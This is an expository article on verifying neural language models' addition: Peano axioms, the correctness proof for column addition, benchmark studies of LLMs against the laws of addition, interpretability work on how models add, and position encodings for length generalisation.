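# Verifying arithmetic in neural language models with formal axioms and induction

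## What it means to verify that a network can add

A neural language model is a program that continues a text one symbol at a time, using numerical parameters fitted to examples. Given "58+67=", a model trained on text with enough arithmetic will usually produce "125". Verifying a model's arithmetic means establishing that its outputs agree with a specification, which is a precise statement of the correct output for every allowed input. The specification for addition is short. Mathematicians of the late nineteenth century characterised the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) by a handful of axioms, and two further equations determine every sum. Researchers have applied this specification to networks by testing them against the laws of addition, training them on steps that resemble an inductive proof, proving facts about their parameters, and passing their output to proof-checking software.

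Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible input pairs, so at some tens of microseconds per pair, a complete test would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore only sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead, using induction for any part that repeats. This is much harder for a neural network than for a circuit or program that somebody designed, because the network's parameters come from a fitting process with no account of what each one is for.

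### The axioms and the two equations

Richard Dedekind published the axioms in 1888, starting from 1 rather than 0, according to Joyce (2005), in *The Dedekind/Peano Axioms*. They now usually bear the name of Giuseppe Peano. In the form that UCLA's *MATH 131AH notes* give, they concern a starting element 0 and an operation S, the successor, which leads from each number to the next:

- 0 is a natural number.
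- If x is a natural number, so is S(x).
- 0 is not the successor of any natural number.
- Different natural numbers have different successors.
- If a set of natural numbers contains 0, and contains the successor of each of its members, then it contains every natural number.

The conditions on successors exclude systems that are too small, such as the numbers 0 to 10 arranged in a circle so that 0 follows 10. The last axiom, the principle of induction, excludes systems with extra elements that repeated successor steps from 0 never reach.

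Induction is also a rule of proof. To show that a property P holds for every natural number, one proves P(0), and then proves that whenever P(n) holds, P(S(n)) holds as well. In first-order logic, the usual setting for formal proof, a formula can generalise over numbers but not over properties, so induction becomes a schema with one instance for each formula P:

P(0) and (for all n, if P(n) then P(S(n))) together imply (for all n, P(n)).

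Peano Lab's *PA axioms, induction, and proof rules* describes a small proof checker in which the user chooses a formula and the checker accepts only the induction axiom for that formula. nLab's *Peano arithmetic* notes that first-order arithmetic also has "nonstandard" models, which are number systems with extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers. This weakness doesn't matter here, because nobody can type such an element into a network.

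Two equations define addition:

x + 0 = x
x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Any particular sum follows from these equations by calculation. For example, 3 + 2 = S(3 + 1) = S(S(3 + 0)) = S(S(3)) = 5. Statements about all numbers can require induction. The first equation gives n + 0 = n directly, but 0 + n = n is not an axiom, and calculation alone cannot prove it while n is a variable. Peano Lab's *Induction and the checked theorem ladder* uses it as the smallest useful exercise in induction. For n = 0, the claim is 0 + 0 = 0, an instance of the first equation. If 0 + n = n, then 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) = S(n) by the second equation, which is the claim for the next number. Commutativity (x + y = y + x) follows by another induction that uses this result and one more lemma, and associativity follows by a third.

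These familiar laws do not pin addition down. A function that returns 0 for every pair of numbers is commutative and associative too. The two defining equations leave no such freedom, and the proof is another short induction. Suppose that two functions f and g both satisfy them: f(x, 0) = x and f(x, S(y)) = S(f(x, y)), and likewise for g. Fix x, and let P(y) be the statement that f(x, y) = g(x, y). P(0) holds because both sides equal x. If P(y) holds, then

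f(x, S(y)) = S(f(x, y)) = S(g(x, y)) = g(x, S(y)),

which is P(S(y)). By induction f and g agree for every y, and since x was arbitrary they are the same function. BookOfProofs' *Addition Of Natural Numbers* gives this argument with two different plus signs in place of f and g. Proving that at least one such function exists takes longer, because "and so on" is not a definition. The UCLA notes collect all the partial functions that start at the right value and obey the recursion as far as they go. Any two of them agree wherever both have a value, so they join into a single function, and induction shows that this function has a value at every number.

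Uniqueness reduces "computes addition" to two conditions on a network's answers. If f(x, y) is the number that a network returns for x and y, and f satisfies both equations for all x and y, then f is addition, however the network computes it. The equations must hold without exception, because a single violation can make infinitely many answers wrong. For example, a function that returns x + y when y is at most 1,000, and x + y + 1 when y is larger, violates the second equation only once for each x, at the step from y = 1,000 to y = 1,001. A test that samples the equations at random would almost certainly miss that step.

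### Column addition and why it is correct

People add by columns of digits, and networks too receive numbers as digits. So a second piece of mathematics has to connect the digits to the specification. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits of the two operands in column i. Each operand has n digits, with zeros in front of the shorter one if necessary. Let kᵢ be the carry into column i, with k₀ = 0. Then

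cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ) mod 10
kᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, and cᵢ is the digit of the result. After the last column, the final carry kₙ becomes the leading digit. A handout from the University of Maryland presents the procedure as a short loop that stores the ones digit first, so the program processes the columns in the order that carries move.

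A column total is never more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Removing 10 at most once therefore leaves a single digit, and in every column

aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ = cᵢ + 10·kᵢ₊₁.

The correctness proof extends this identity from one column to any number of them. Write Aₘ, Bₘ and Cₘ for the numbers formed by the lowest m digits of the two operands and of the result. The invariant, a statement that stays true after every column, is

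Aₘ + Bₘ = Cₘ + 10ᵐ·kₘ.

For m = 0 there are no digits yet and the carry is 0, so both sides are 0. Suppose that the invariant holds after m columns. The next column adds 10ᵐ·(aₘ + bₘ) to the left side, and so

Aₘ₊₁ + Bₘ₊₁ = Cₘ + 10ᵐ·(aₘ + bₘ + kₘ) = Cₘ + 10ᵐ·cₘ + 10ᵐ⁺¹·kₘ₊₁ = Cₘ₊₁ + 10ᵐ⁺¹·kₘ₊₁.

That is the invariant after m + 1 columns. After all n columns, the right side is the written result with the final carry in front. Regrouping the terms relies on commutativity, associativity and the distributive law, which are theorems of Peano arithmetic, so the correctness of the column method follows from the two equations.

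For 58 + 67, the first column gives 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The invariant is then 8 + 7 = 5 + 10·1. The second column gives 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 1, and the invariant is now 58 + 67 = 25 + 100·1. The final carry goes in front, giving 125.

Several formal versions exist for binary digits. Dartmouth's *Algorithms with numbers, Intro to Algorithms Analysis* (2020) multiplies each column's identity by the matching power of 2 and sums the results, which cancels every carry except the final one. *Theory Carries*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, instead defines the carry into a position directly from the two numbers, and contains machine-checked proofs that these carries obey the column rules and never exceed 1. In *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, Goguen (2006) proved an adding circuit of any width correct by induction on the width, using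 an invariant of the same form as the one above. The induction step took his software 158 rewriting steps and relied on lemmas whose proofs he left to the reader.

The induction step requires checking only 200 cases for a decimal column, because each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry has two. In binary, eight cases are enough. Passing these checks guarantees correct addition for numbers of any length only if the mechanism does the same thing in every column and passes only the carry to the next one. A program's loop makes this condition easy to see, but for a network someone has to prove it or build the network so that it holds.

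### What a language model does with a sum

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be single characters or longer strings. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) mostly used one token per character and a network of about 10.6 million parameters, trained from a random starting point. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters, also called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the examples. To produce an answer, the surrounding program picks a token (often the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the network again, so the answer "125" takes three rounds when each character is a token.

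This process includes no rule for carrying. The weights may end up implementing the column method, or another method that gives the same results on the training examples but different results elsewhere.

Writing the answer from left to right also makes addition harder, because the first digit can depend on every column. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000. A model therefore has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. Lee and colleagues found that small models learned addition from far fewer examples when the training data gave the result in reverse, starting with the ones digit.

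Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compute how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mix in information from those tokens. For addition, attention has to bring together the two digits in each column. Attention by itself takes little account of order, so developers usually add a positional encoding, which represents where each token is in the sequence. An absolute encoding represents each position separately, so a position that never occurred in training may have an encoding that training never adjusted. A relative encoding represents the distances between tokens instead. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that relative encodings enabled models trained on 5-digit addition to add 20-digit numbers correctly.

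A scratchpad, or chain of thought, is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In one format that Lee and colleagues tested, the scratchpad for 128 + 367 records 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 with digit 5 and carry 1, then 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 with carry 0, then 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, and then the answer 495. The model writes down each carry and can use it in the next step, so each step resembles one line of the column method. But each line of the scratchpad is additional output that can be wrong, and a correct answer may follow faulty steps.

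### Longer numbers and larger numbers

Most claims that a model has "learned to add" are based on its performance on inputs outside the training data, which can be longer or larger than those in training. Length generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs with more digits or symbols than any in training. Magnitude generalisation is correct behaviour on numbers larger in value than any in training, whether or not they take more symbols to write. In ordinary notation the two occur together, because a longer number is also larger.

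Zero-padding separates generalisation in magnitude from generalisation in length. Suppose every operand is padded to eight digits, and the training data contains only sums of numbers below 1,000, such as 00000058 + 00000067. A test on 48213907 + 30551268 then uses values far beyond the training range, but the input is no longer than before, and the network has processed every position many times. The difference is that positions that always held a 0 in training now hold other digits. A model that passes this test has generalised in magnitude, but the result is not evidence that it can add nine-digit numbers, which do not fit the format.

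The literature often uses "length generalisation" both for handling longer inputs and for handling more significant digits within a fixed input size. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) fixes the written length of operands in advance, trains on numbers with fewer digits, and tests up to the full width. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also fixes the operand space in advance, and reports a model that handles 26 digits, and in some training runs 30, after training on at most four. Both papers use the second sense. Padding can also make learning easier. In *Position Coupling* (2024), a one-layer transformer reached near-perfect accuracy on longer sums when the data combined zero-padding with reversed digits, while *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) found padding helpful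 but not strictly necessary.

A test input can be new even if it is no longer or larger than the training inputs. *Nothing from Something* (2026) leaves one digit at a time out of a model's arithmetic training, then tests the model on sums that contain that digit. The model had the most trouble without the lowest and highest digits, which are 0 and 9 in base 10 and 0 and 7 in base 8. Lee and colleagues trained models on every operand length up to a limit except one, and the models did badly on the missing length although they had seen both shorter and longer sums. A model that had learned the column method would have handled the missing length without trouble.

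### Four things one can verify

The claim that a model's arithmetic is verified can be about one answer, one written derivation, a trained network on a finite range of inputs, or a trained network on all inputs.

A single answer is the easiest thing to verify. A calculator can confirm that 58 + 67 is 125, but this guarantees only that one output. Such a check is enough for many uses, and it works equally well when the network is unreliable, because a wrong answer fails it.

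To verify a written derivation, a checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. The lines may be steps of column addition, or applications of the Peano axioms in a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof. It doesn't matter what produced the derivation. In Peano Lab, for instance, the programs that construct proofs are untrusted, and only the small checker at the end decides whether a proof is valid. A single derivation can cover infinitely many numbers, as a proof of x + y = y + x does. Such a proof is about addition itself, so the model that wrote it may still get the next sum wrong.

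Verifying a trained network on a finite range means showing that its particular weights, with a fixed way of choosing each output token, give the right result for every input up to some limit. For two operands below 100, researchers can run all 10,000 pairs. For operands of up to ten digits there are 10²⁰ pairs, which would take about 3,000 years to test at a billion per second. Beyond small ranges, researchers must therefore either test a sample, which supports only a statistical claim, or construct an argument from the weights. In both cases, the result applies only to the network they examined and no longer applies after further training.

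No amount of running the network can establish that it adds correctly for all inputs. That requires an induction step, which is a proof that, for every m, if the network has handled m columns correctly, it will also handle the next one correctly. A transformer with a fixed maximum input length cannot receive longer numbers, so a theorem about unlimited addition has to concern an idealised version without that limit. A network that takes in one pair of digits at a time and keeps only the carry has no such limit built in, so the induction over columns can apply to it directly.

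## Large language models tested against the laws of addition

Nobody has constructed an induction over columns for a large commercial language model. Most developers keep the weights of their best models private, and even public weights contain no visible loop over the columns. Researchers have therefore tested these models from outside, and some have checked the answers against the algebraic laws of addition as well as the correct sums. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind to find out whether models follow a general rule or reproduce familiar patterns of digits. They argued that a system that follows the rule should treat A + B and B + A alike, work equally well when other symbols replace the digits, and not become more accurate as the numbers get longer.

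The 100,000 test problems use operands from 0 to almost 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. They include all pairs of numbers below 100, random pairs of equal length from 3 to 20 digits, and extra pairs between 2⁴⁹ and 2⁶⁴. Each pair appears in both orders, which allows 50,000 comparisons. The abstract refers to 12 leading models, but the full results cover 38, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and many smaller models with public weights. Most models answered each problem ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. Several of the more expensive models answered only a tenth of the problems, once each. The standard prompt told every model to think step by step before its final answer, so the models could write out their carries.

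On ordinary digits, final accuracy ranged from 19.59% for Llama 2 7B to 99.81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many models did worse on operands of 4 to 6 digits than on shorter ones, then recovered at 8 to 10 digits. Yan and colleagues took this recovery as a sign that the models use separate tricks for particular lengths.

### What a broken law proves

Yan and colleagues counted a violation of commutativity when a model gave the correct sum in one order and a wrong sum in the other. At temperature 0 with a threshold of five runs out of ten, Llama 3.1 8B violated the law on 13,324 of the 50,000 pairs, Llama 3 8B on 11,918 and Qwen2.5 7B on 7,442. The highest count, 26.6% of the pairs, exceeds the "up to 20%" in the abstract.

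Ordinary errors are enough to explain counts of this size. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its errors on A + B and B + A are unrelated, it will be right on A + B and wrong on B + A in a fraction p(1 − p) of pairs. Qwen2.5 7B's overall accuracy of 83.00% gives about 7,060 such pairs, close to the 7,442 observed. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy of 43.34% gives about 12,280, compared with 13,324 observed. The comparison is rough because accuracy varies with length and temperature. If the counts also include pairs with the error in the other order, as one passage in the paper suggests, unrelated errors would produce nearly twice as many violations as the models showed.

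The stricter threshold of ten runs out of ten gives better evidence that the order of the addends affects the model's answers. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B still violated commutativity on 1,771 pairs by this standard, and chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent split. Low counts are harder to interpret, because a model that is almost always wrong can rarely violate commutativity in this sense. When letters replaced the digits, Llama 3.1 8B had only 49 violations at the threshold of five, but it got fewer than 1% of the sums right.

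A single violation of a law of addition shows that a model does not always add correctly. If it gives different answers to A + B and B + A, at least one answer is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing the sum.

A model can pass tests of commutativity, associativity and identity without computing addition. The function max(a, b), which returns the larger of two numbers, is commutative. It is also associative, because either grouping of three numbers returns the largest, and its identity is 0, because max(a, 0) = a. A machine that computed max would therefore pass every test of these three laws, yet its answer would be wrong for every pair of positive numbers. It would not always satisfy the successor equation, x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is y + 1. For x = 5 and y = 2, the left side becomes max(5, 3) = 5 and the right side becomes max(5, 2) + 1 = 6. The equation fails whenever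 x is greater than y, so a few random tests would detect the error.

A more realistic example is column addition without carries, which turns 58 + 67 into 15, since 8 + 7 leaves 5 and 5 + 6 leaves 1. It satisfies the same three laws, because addition modulo 10 satisfies them in each column. But it too fails the successor equation. 9 + S(0) should equal S(9 + 0) = 10, but without a carry the answer is 0.

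Associativity becomes decisive when it is combined with correct results for adding 0 and 1. Suppose that f is associative, that f(x, 0) = x, and that f(x, 1) = S(x) for every x. Then

f(x, S(y)) = f(x, f(y, 1)) = f(f(x, y), 1) = S(f(x, y)).

This is the second defining equation, so f must be addition and is therefore commutative. But these conditions must hold for all numbers, and Yan and colleagues tested only 100,000 problems, leaving almost all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ ordered pairs of numbers below 2⁶⁴ untested.

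Networks can also learn laws without learning to add. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on symbolic expressions that never specified numerical values. After 10,000 to 20,000 training examples, the models exceeded 99% test accuracy on commutativity, with no sign that they calculated anything. Randomly selected unseen sums can be an equally weak test of addition. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, built a simple baseline that only recombines column cases from its training set. The baseline solved every sum in a random held-out fifth of the two-digit problems, but none in a test set designed around sustained carrying.

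### Letters in place of digits

To test whether models could add in another notation, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols. In one version, the digits 0 to 9 became u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c. The prompt gave the sum of every pair of symbols, explained how to align the operands and carry, and worked through two examples. In this notation, 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The following are percentages of correct final answers from Yan and colleagues:

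| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81 | 7.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.16 | 55.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92 | 16.14 |
| GPT-4o | 93.39 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63 | 4.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.19 | 27.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.34 | 0.57 |

According to the abstract, accuracy with symbols was at most 7.5%, but several models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the distilled version of Llama, both trained to reason at length before answering, kept much more of their accuracy than most other models. The sums were even harder when each familiar digit stood for a different digit. Qwen2.5 7B then solved only 1.30% of sums with one to three digits and none of the longer ones.

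It's unclear how much this test reveals about ordinary addition. A pocket calculator adds reliably but would score zero, because it has no keys for the letters. The specification of addition concerns numbers, and a system can satisfy it in decimal notation while failing in every other notation. The tokeniser may also merge letters into chunks that don't match the columns. A low score therefore counts against the claim that a model has an abstract procedure it can apply to any symbols, but it doesn't show what procedure the model uses for digits.

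Further training did not produce one procedure for both digits and letters either. After Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary sums, its accuracy rose from 83.00% to 97.17% on digits but was 0.00% on letters. When they trained it on letters instead, it scored 30.66% on letters and 0.00% on digits.

Yan and colleagues also stated the rules of ordinary column addition in the prompt, together with worked examples. They used another language model, Phi-4, to judge whether each written solution handled its carries correctly. Phi-4 accepted 74.49% of Qwen2.5 7B's solutions with the plain prompt, and 38.28%, 55.08% and 41.54% with three versions of the rule prompt. The 29.49% drop in performance that the abstract attributes to explicit rules is for this model alone. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5 7B to explain addition in its own words before calculating, Phi-4 accepted 72.09%.

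This part of the experiment covers six models with at most 11 billion parameters each, and not all of them did worse with the rule prompts. Llama 3.2 11B's score rose from 17.35% to 19.70% with one rule prompt, and to 27.47% when it explained addition first. The rule prompts also changed the required format and added examples, so the effect may not come from the rules. Phi-4's judgements are another source of error. It accepted the carries in only 90.28% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions, although 99.81% of the final answers were correct.

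### How pretrained models produce a sum

Yan and colleagues infer from the models' answers that the models use pattern matching, but acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism. Other researchers have examined the internal workings of models, mostly on short problems. Besides attention, a transformer contains layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately and consist of many units called neurons. A neuron may respond to even numbers without affecting the model's answer, so researchers change or remove a component's activity and measure the effect on the answer.

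Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the components that do arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Each operand and answer fitted into one token, which limited Llama 3 8B to numbers up to 1,000, so the model had to produce the whole answer in a single run, without written steps. One experiment used activation patching. The researchers gave the model "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". The component mattered if the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose. The components selected this way accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, and about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough for correct answers.

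Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties of one operand, such as whether it was even. Many small contributions to the same number together determined the answer, and Nikankin and colleagues called this combination a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing neurons for several patterns that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than removing an equal number of unrelated neurons.

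Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The internal state for a number a was close to a linear combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each number has a position on a line and an angle on each of four circles, which together form a generalised helix. The model can add two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. For 58 + 67, the angles on the circle with T = 10 add up to the angle for 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with T = 100, they add up to the angle for 25, and the position on the line distinguishes 125 from 25.

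Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving the model a problem with a changed first operand, then inserting the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21. Inserting the whole original state raised it by 8.34, and inserting a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect. Removing the helix directions from the state harmed performance roughly as much as removing the whole state.

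Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They traced how learned features influenced one another and the output, and tested such connections by suppressing features or substituting others. For 36 + 59, they described two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, while the other works like a small table of last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together, the two paths select 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying a 1, not the two paths they had found.

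Much of this evidence is consistent. A neuron that responds to the last digit can use the circle with T = 10, and a neuron for results between 150 and 180 needs only an approximate size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division, in which MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly determine properties such as whether it is even. Researchers disagree about whether these parts carry out one procedure for all inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that they do. Adding angles is exact in principle, but GPT-J solved only 80.5% of the 10,000 problems and Pythia 77.2%, compared with 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-J and Pythia, at least, must carry out any such procedure inexactly. Both patching experiments also used only problems that the model had solved, so they are better evidence of how the models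 succeed than of why they fail.

The patching experiments do not cover numbers that occupy several tokens, where carries have to pass between tokens. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma 2 2B on operands of up to nine digits and reports that the model had not learned a general algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state, and found that different parts of a multi-digit sum became readable at different layers of Llama 3 8B. However, probes can also read information that the model did not compute. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) could read a number's remainders, such as the one after division by 8, equally well from a trained network and from one with random weights. These remainders are already determined by the last few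 digits of the input.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a heuristic that predicts particular errors on longer numbers. According to this account, a model writing from left to right looks only one column ahead for the incoming carry. That usually works, but not when the two digits in that column add up to 9. For example, 147 + 251 is 398, while 147 + 258 is 405. The hundreds and tens digits are the same in both problems, so only the last column determines whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

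### Accuracy on long sums and products

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found the same type of error in much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated 100 random sums of two equally long numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and all did much worse on longer numbers unless they could run code. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not cover systems released later in 2026.

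Close carry errors and misalignment errors together accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from one that totals 10. In a misalignment error, it adds the operands as if one had been shifted sideways. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted an operand by three digits, and the Gemini models most often by one.

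The tokeniser probably explains these shifts. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, starting from the left, with any remaining one or two digits in a final token. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. This pattern also weakens the inference that Yan and colleagues drew from their uneven accuracy curves, because accuracy can rise with length when the digits divide more neatly into tokens.

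Errors on close carries looked largely independent of each other. If a sum contains n close carries and the model mishandles each with probability p, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15. At p = 1%, the model would handle all 15 correctly 86% of the time. For any fixed p above zero, this probability approaches zero as the numbers grow, so a very low error rate per column does not mean the model has a method that works for numbers of every length. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B particularly well, but several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicts.

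Bie and colleagues did not compare answers with and without reasoning. Yan and colleagues tested related models with different training, and the results on ordinary digits were mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98.10% and its thinking version 91.07%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.92% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 97.39%. But a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 53.23%, higher than the 43.34% for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so these are comparisons between types of training and do not isolate the effect of writing out steps.

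Yan and colleagues tested two small models on multiplication, which was harder for them than addition. Llama 3.1 8B solved 9.92% of the products and Qwen2.5 7B solved 17.29%. In written multiplication, one column can combine many products of digits. The carry can therefore grow with the length of the operands, so a fixed table like the 200 cases for decimal addition is not enough.

### Leaving the sum to a calculator

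A language model can write a line of Python and have the interpreter calculate a sum, which takes less computation and is far more reliable than training a network to add 100-digit numbers. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually did this, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not drop far below 100%. For anyone who only needs a correct sum, this is a strong argument against relying on the network's own arithmetic.

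The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the calculator or copied its result incorrectly. Suppose a user asks for a + b. The model passes a′ and b′ to the calculator, receives a′ + b′, and writes c as its answer. The answer is correct for the right reason only if a′ = a, b′ = b and c = a′ + b′. The calculator returns the correct sum of the numbers it receives, but the network still has to copy the operands and the result correctly. A surrounding program can reduce this risk by checking the operands against the question and inserting the result directly into the answer.

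That safeguard is harder to apply when the question does not state the sum. Yan and colleagues mention calculating doses and rebalancing investment portfolios, where arithmetic is often an unstated step in a longer task. The model then has to recognise that it needs to calculate, find the right numbers in the text and choose the right operation. Bie and colleagues accept that tools could probably fix the addition errors they found. Their wider concern is undiscovered weaknesses, for which developers would not know to supply a tool.

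## Transformers trained on short sums and tested on long ones

People outside the AI companies rarely know which sums a commercial model was trained on, so they cannot tell whether a correct 40-digit answer involved length generalisation. To study it, researchers train small transformers from scratch on sums they generate themselves, up to a set length, and then test them on longer ones. By 2024, models trained on numbers of at most 30 digits could add most pairs of 200-digit numbers. Much of that progress came from changing how the network receives the position of each digit.

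### Writing the lowest digit first

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, found that accuracy depended heavily on how they wrote the numbers. Their model failed to learn five-digit addition when the tokeniser merged digits into chunks such as "32", and it struggled even when every digit was a separate token. It learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits once each digit came with a token for its place value, so that 32 became "3 10e1 2". Later methods give the network information about place value in other ways.

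Lee and colleagues left the operands alone and reversed the answer. With answers in the ordinary order, their models never reached 100% accuracy. With reversed answers they did, and accuracy rose abruptly once the training set was large enough. The arithmetic of carrying explains why this order is easier. Suppose that the model is about to write the digit in column i + 1 of a reversed answer. It needs the two operand digits in that column and the incoming carry. The carry does not appear in the text, but three digits from the previous column determine it:

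kᵢ₊₁ = 1 exactly when cᵢ < aᵢ + bᵢ.

Column i produces a carry exactly when its written digit cᵢ is less than aᵢ + bᵢ. If the column's total reaches 10, cᵢ is 10 less than the total, and so less than aᵢ + bᵢ. Otherwise, cᵢ is either equal to aᵢ + bᵢ or 1 larger. In 653 + 49, for example, the ones column totals 12 and the model writes 2, which is less than 3 + 9, so there is a carry. The tens column then totals 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and the model writes 0, which is less than 5 + 4, so there is another. Five digits (aᵢ, bᵢ, cᵢ, aᵢ₊₁ and bᵢ₊₁) are therefore always enough to determine the next digit of the sum, however long the operands are.

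Reversing the answer did not produce length generalisation. The models of Lee and colleagues were accurate at the lengths in their training data but did badly beyond them, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned a mapping tied to those lengths rather than a flexible algorithm. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues traced the remaining difficulty to finding the right pair of digits to add. This step changes with every new length, while adding the pair with the carry has a fixed number of cases. When their models trained on 10-digit sums got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added digits next to the correct ones.

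### Giving matching digits the same position

In May 2024, two groups published nearly the same remedy. A transformer with an absolute positional encoding adds a learned vector for each token's position to the vector for the token itself. Positions normally run 1, 2, 3 and so on through the text, but both groups gave digits in the same column the same position number.

*Position Coupling* pads the shorter operand and the answer with zeros, and reverses the answer. For 653 + 49 = 702, with a starting number of 6, the positions are:

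| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The ones digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 all have position 7. To produce the 7 in the answer, the model works from the token before it, which is the 0 at position 7. It needs the operand digits 6 and 0, which are at the next lower position. It can detect the carry from the three digits at position 7, because 0 is less than 5 + 4. The model can therefore handle every column by attending to the current position and the one below it. In a small model trained on sums of up to five digits, the researchers found almost exactly this arrangement. One attention head (a unit that performs its own attention operation) collected the two digits to add, and another collected the three digits that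 determine the carry.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, called their version Abacus embeddings. They reversed the operands as well as the answer, used no padding, and counted from the start of each number:

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

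Both groups started the numbering at a random point during training, because short sums would leave the vectors for higher positions untrained if it always began at 1. Under the Abacus scheme, the digits of a three-digit number may be at positions 74, 75 and 76 in one batch and at 12, 13 and 14 in another. Every vector receives some training this way, although no example has more than 20 columns. The highest position number used in training still limits the length of the sums the model can process. In its main experiments, *Position Coupling* sets this number to allow operands of up to 200 digits.

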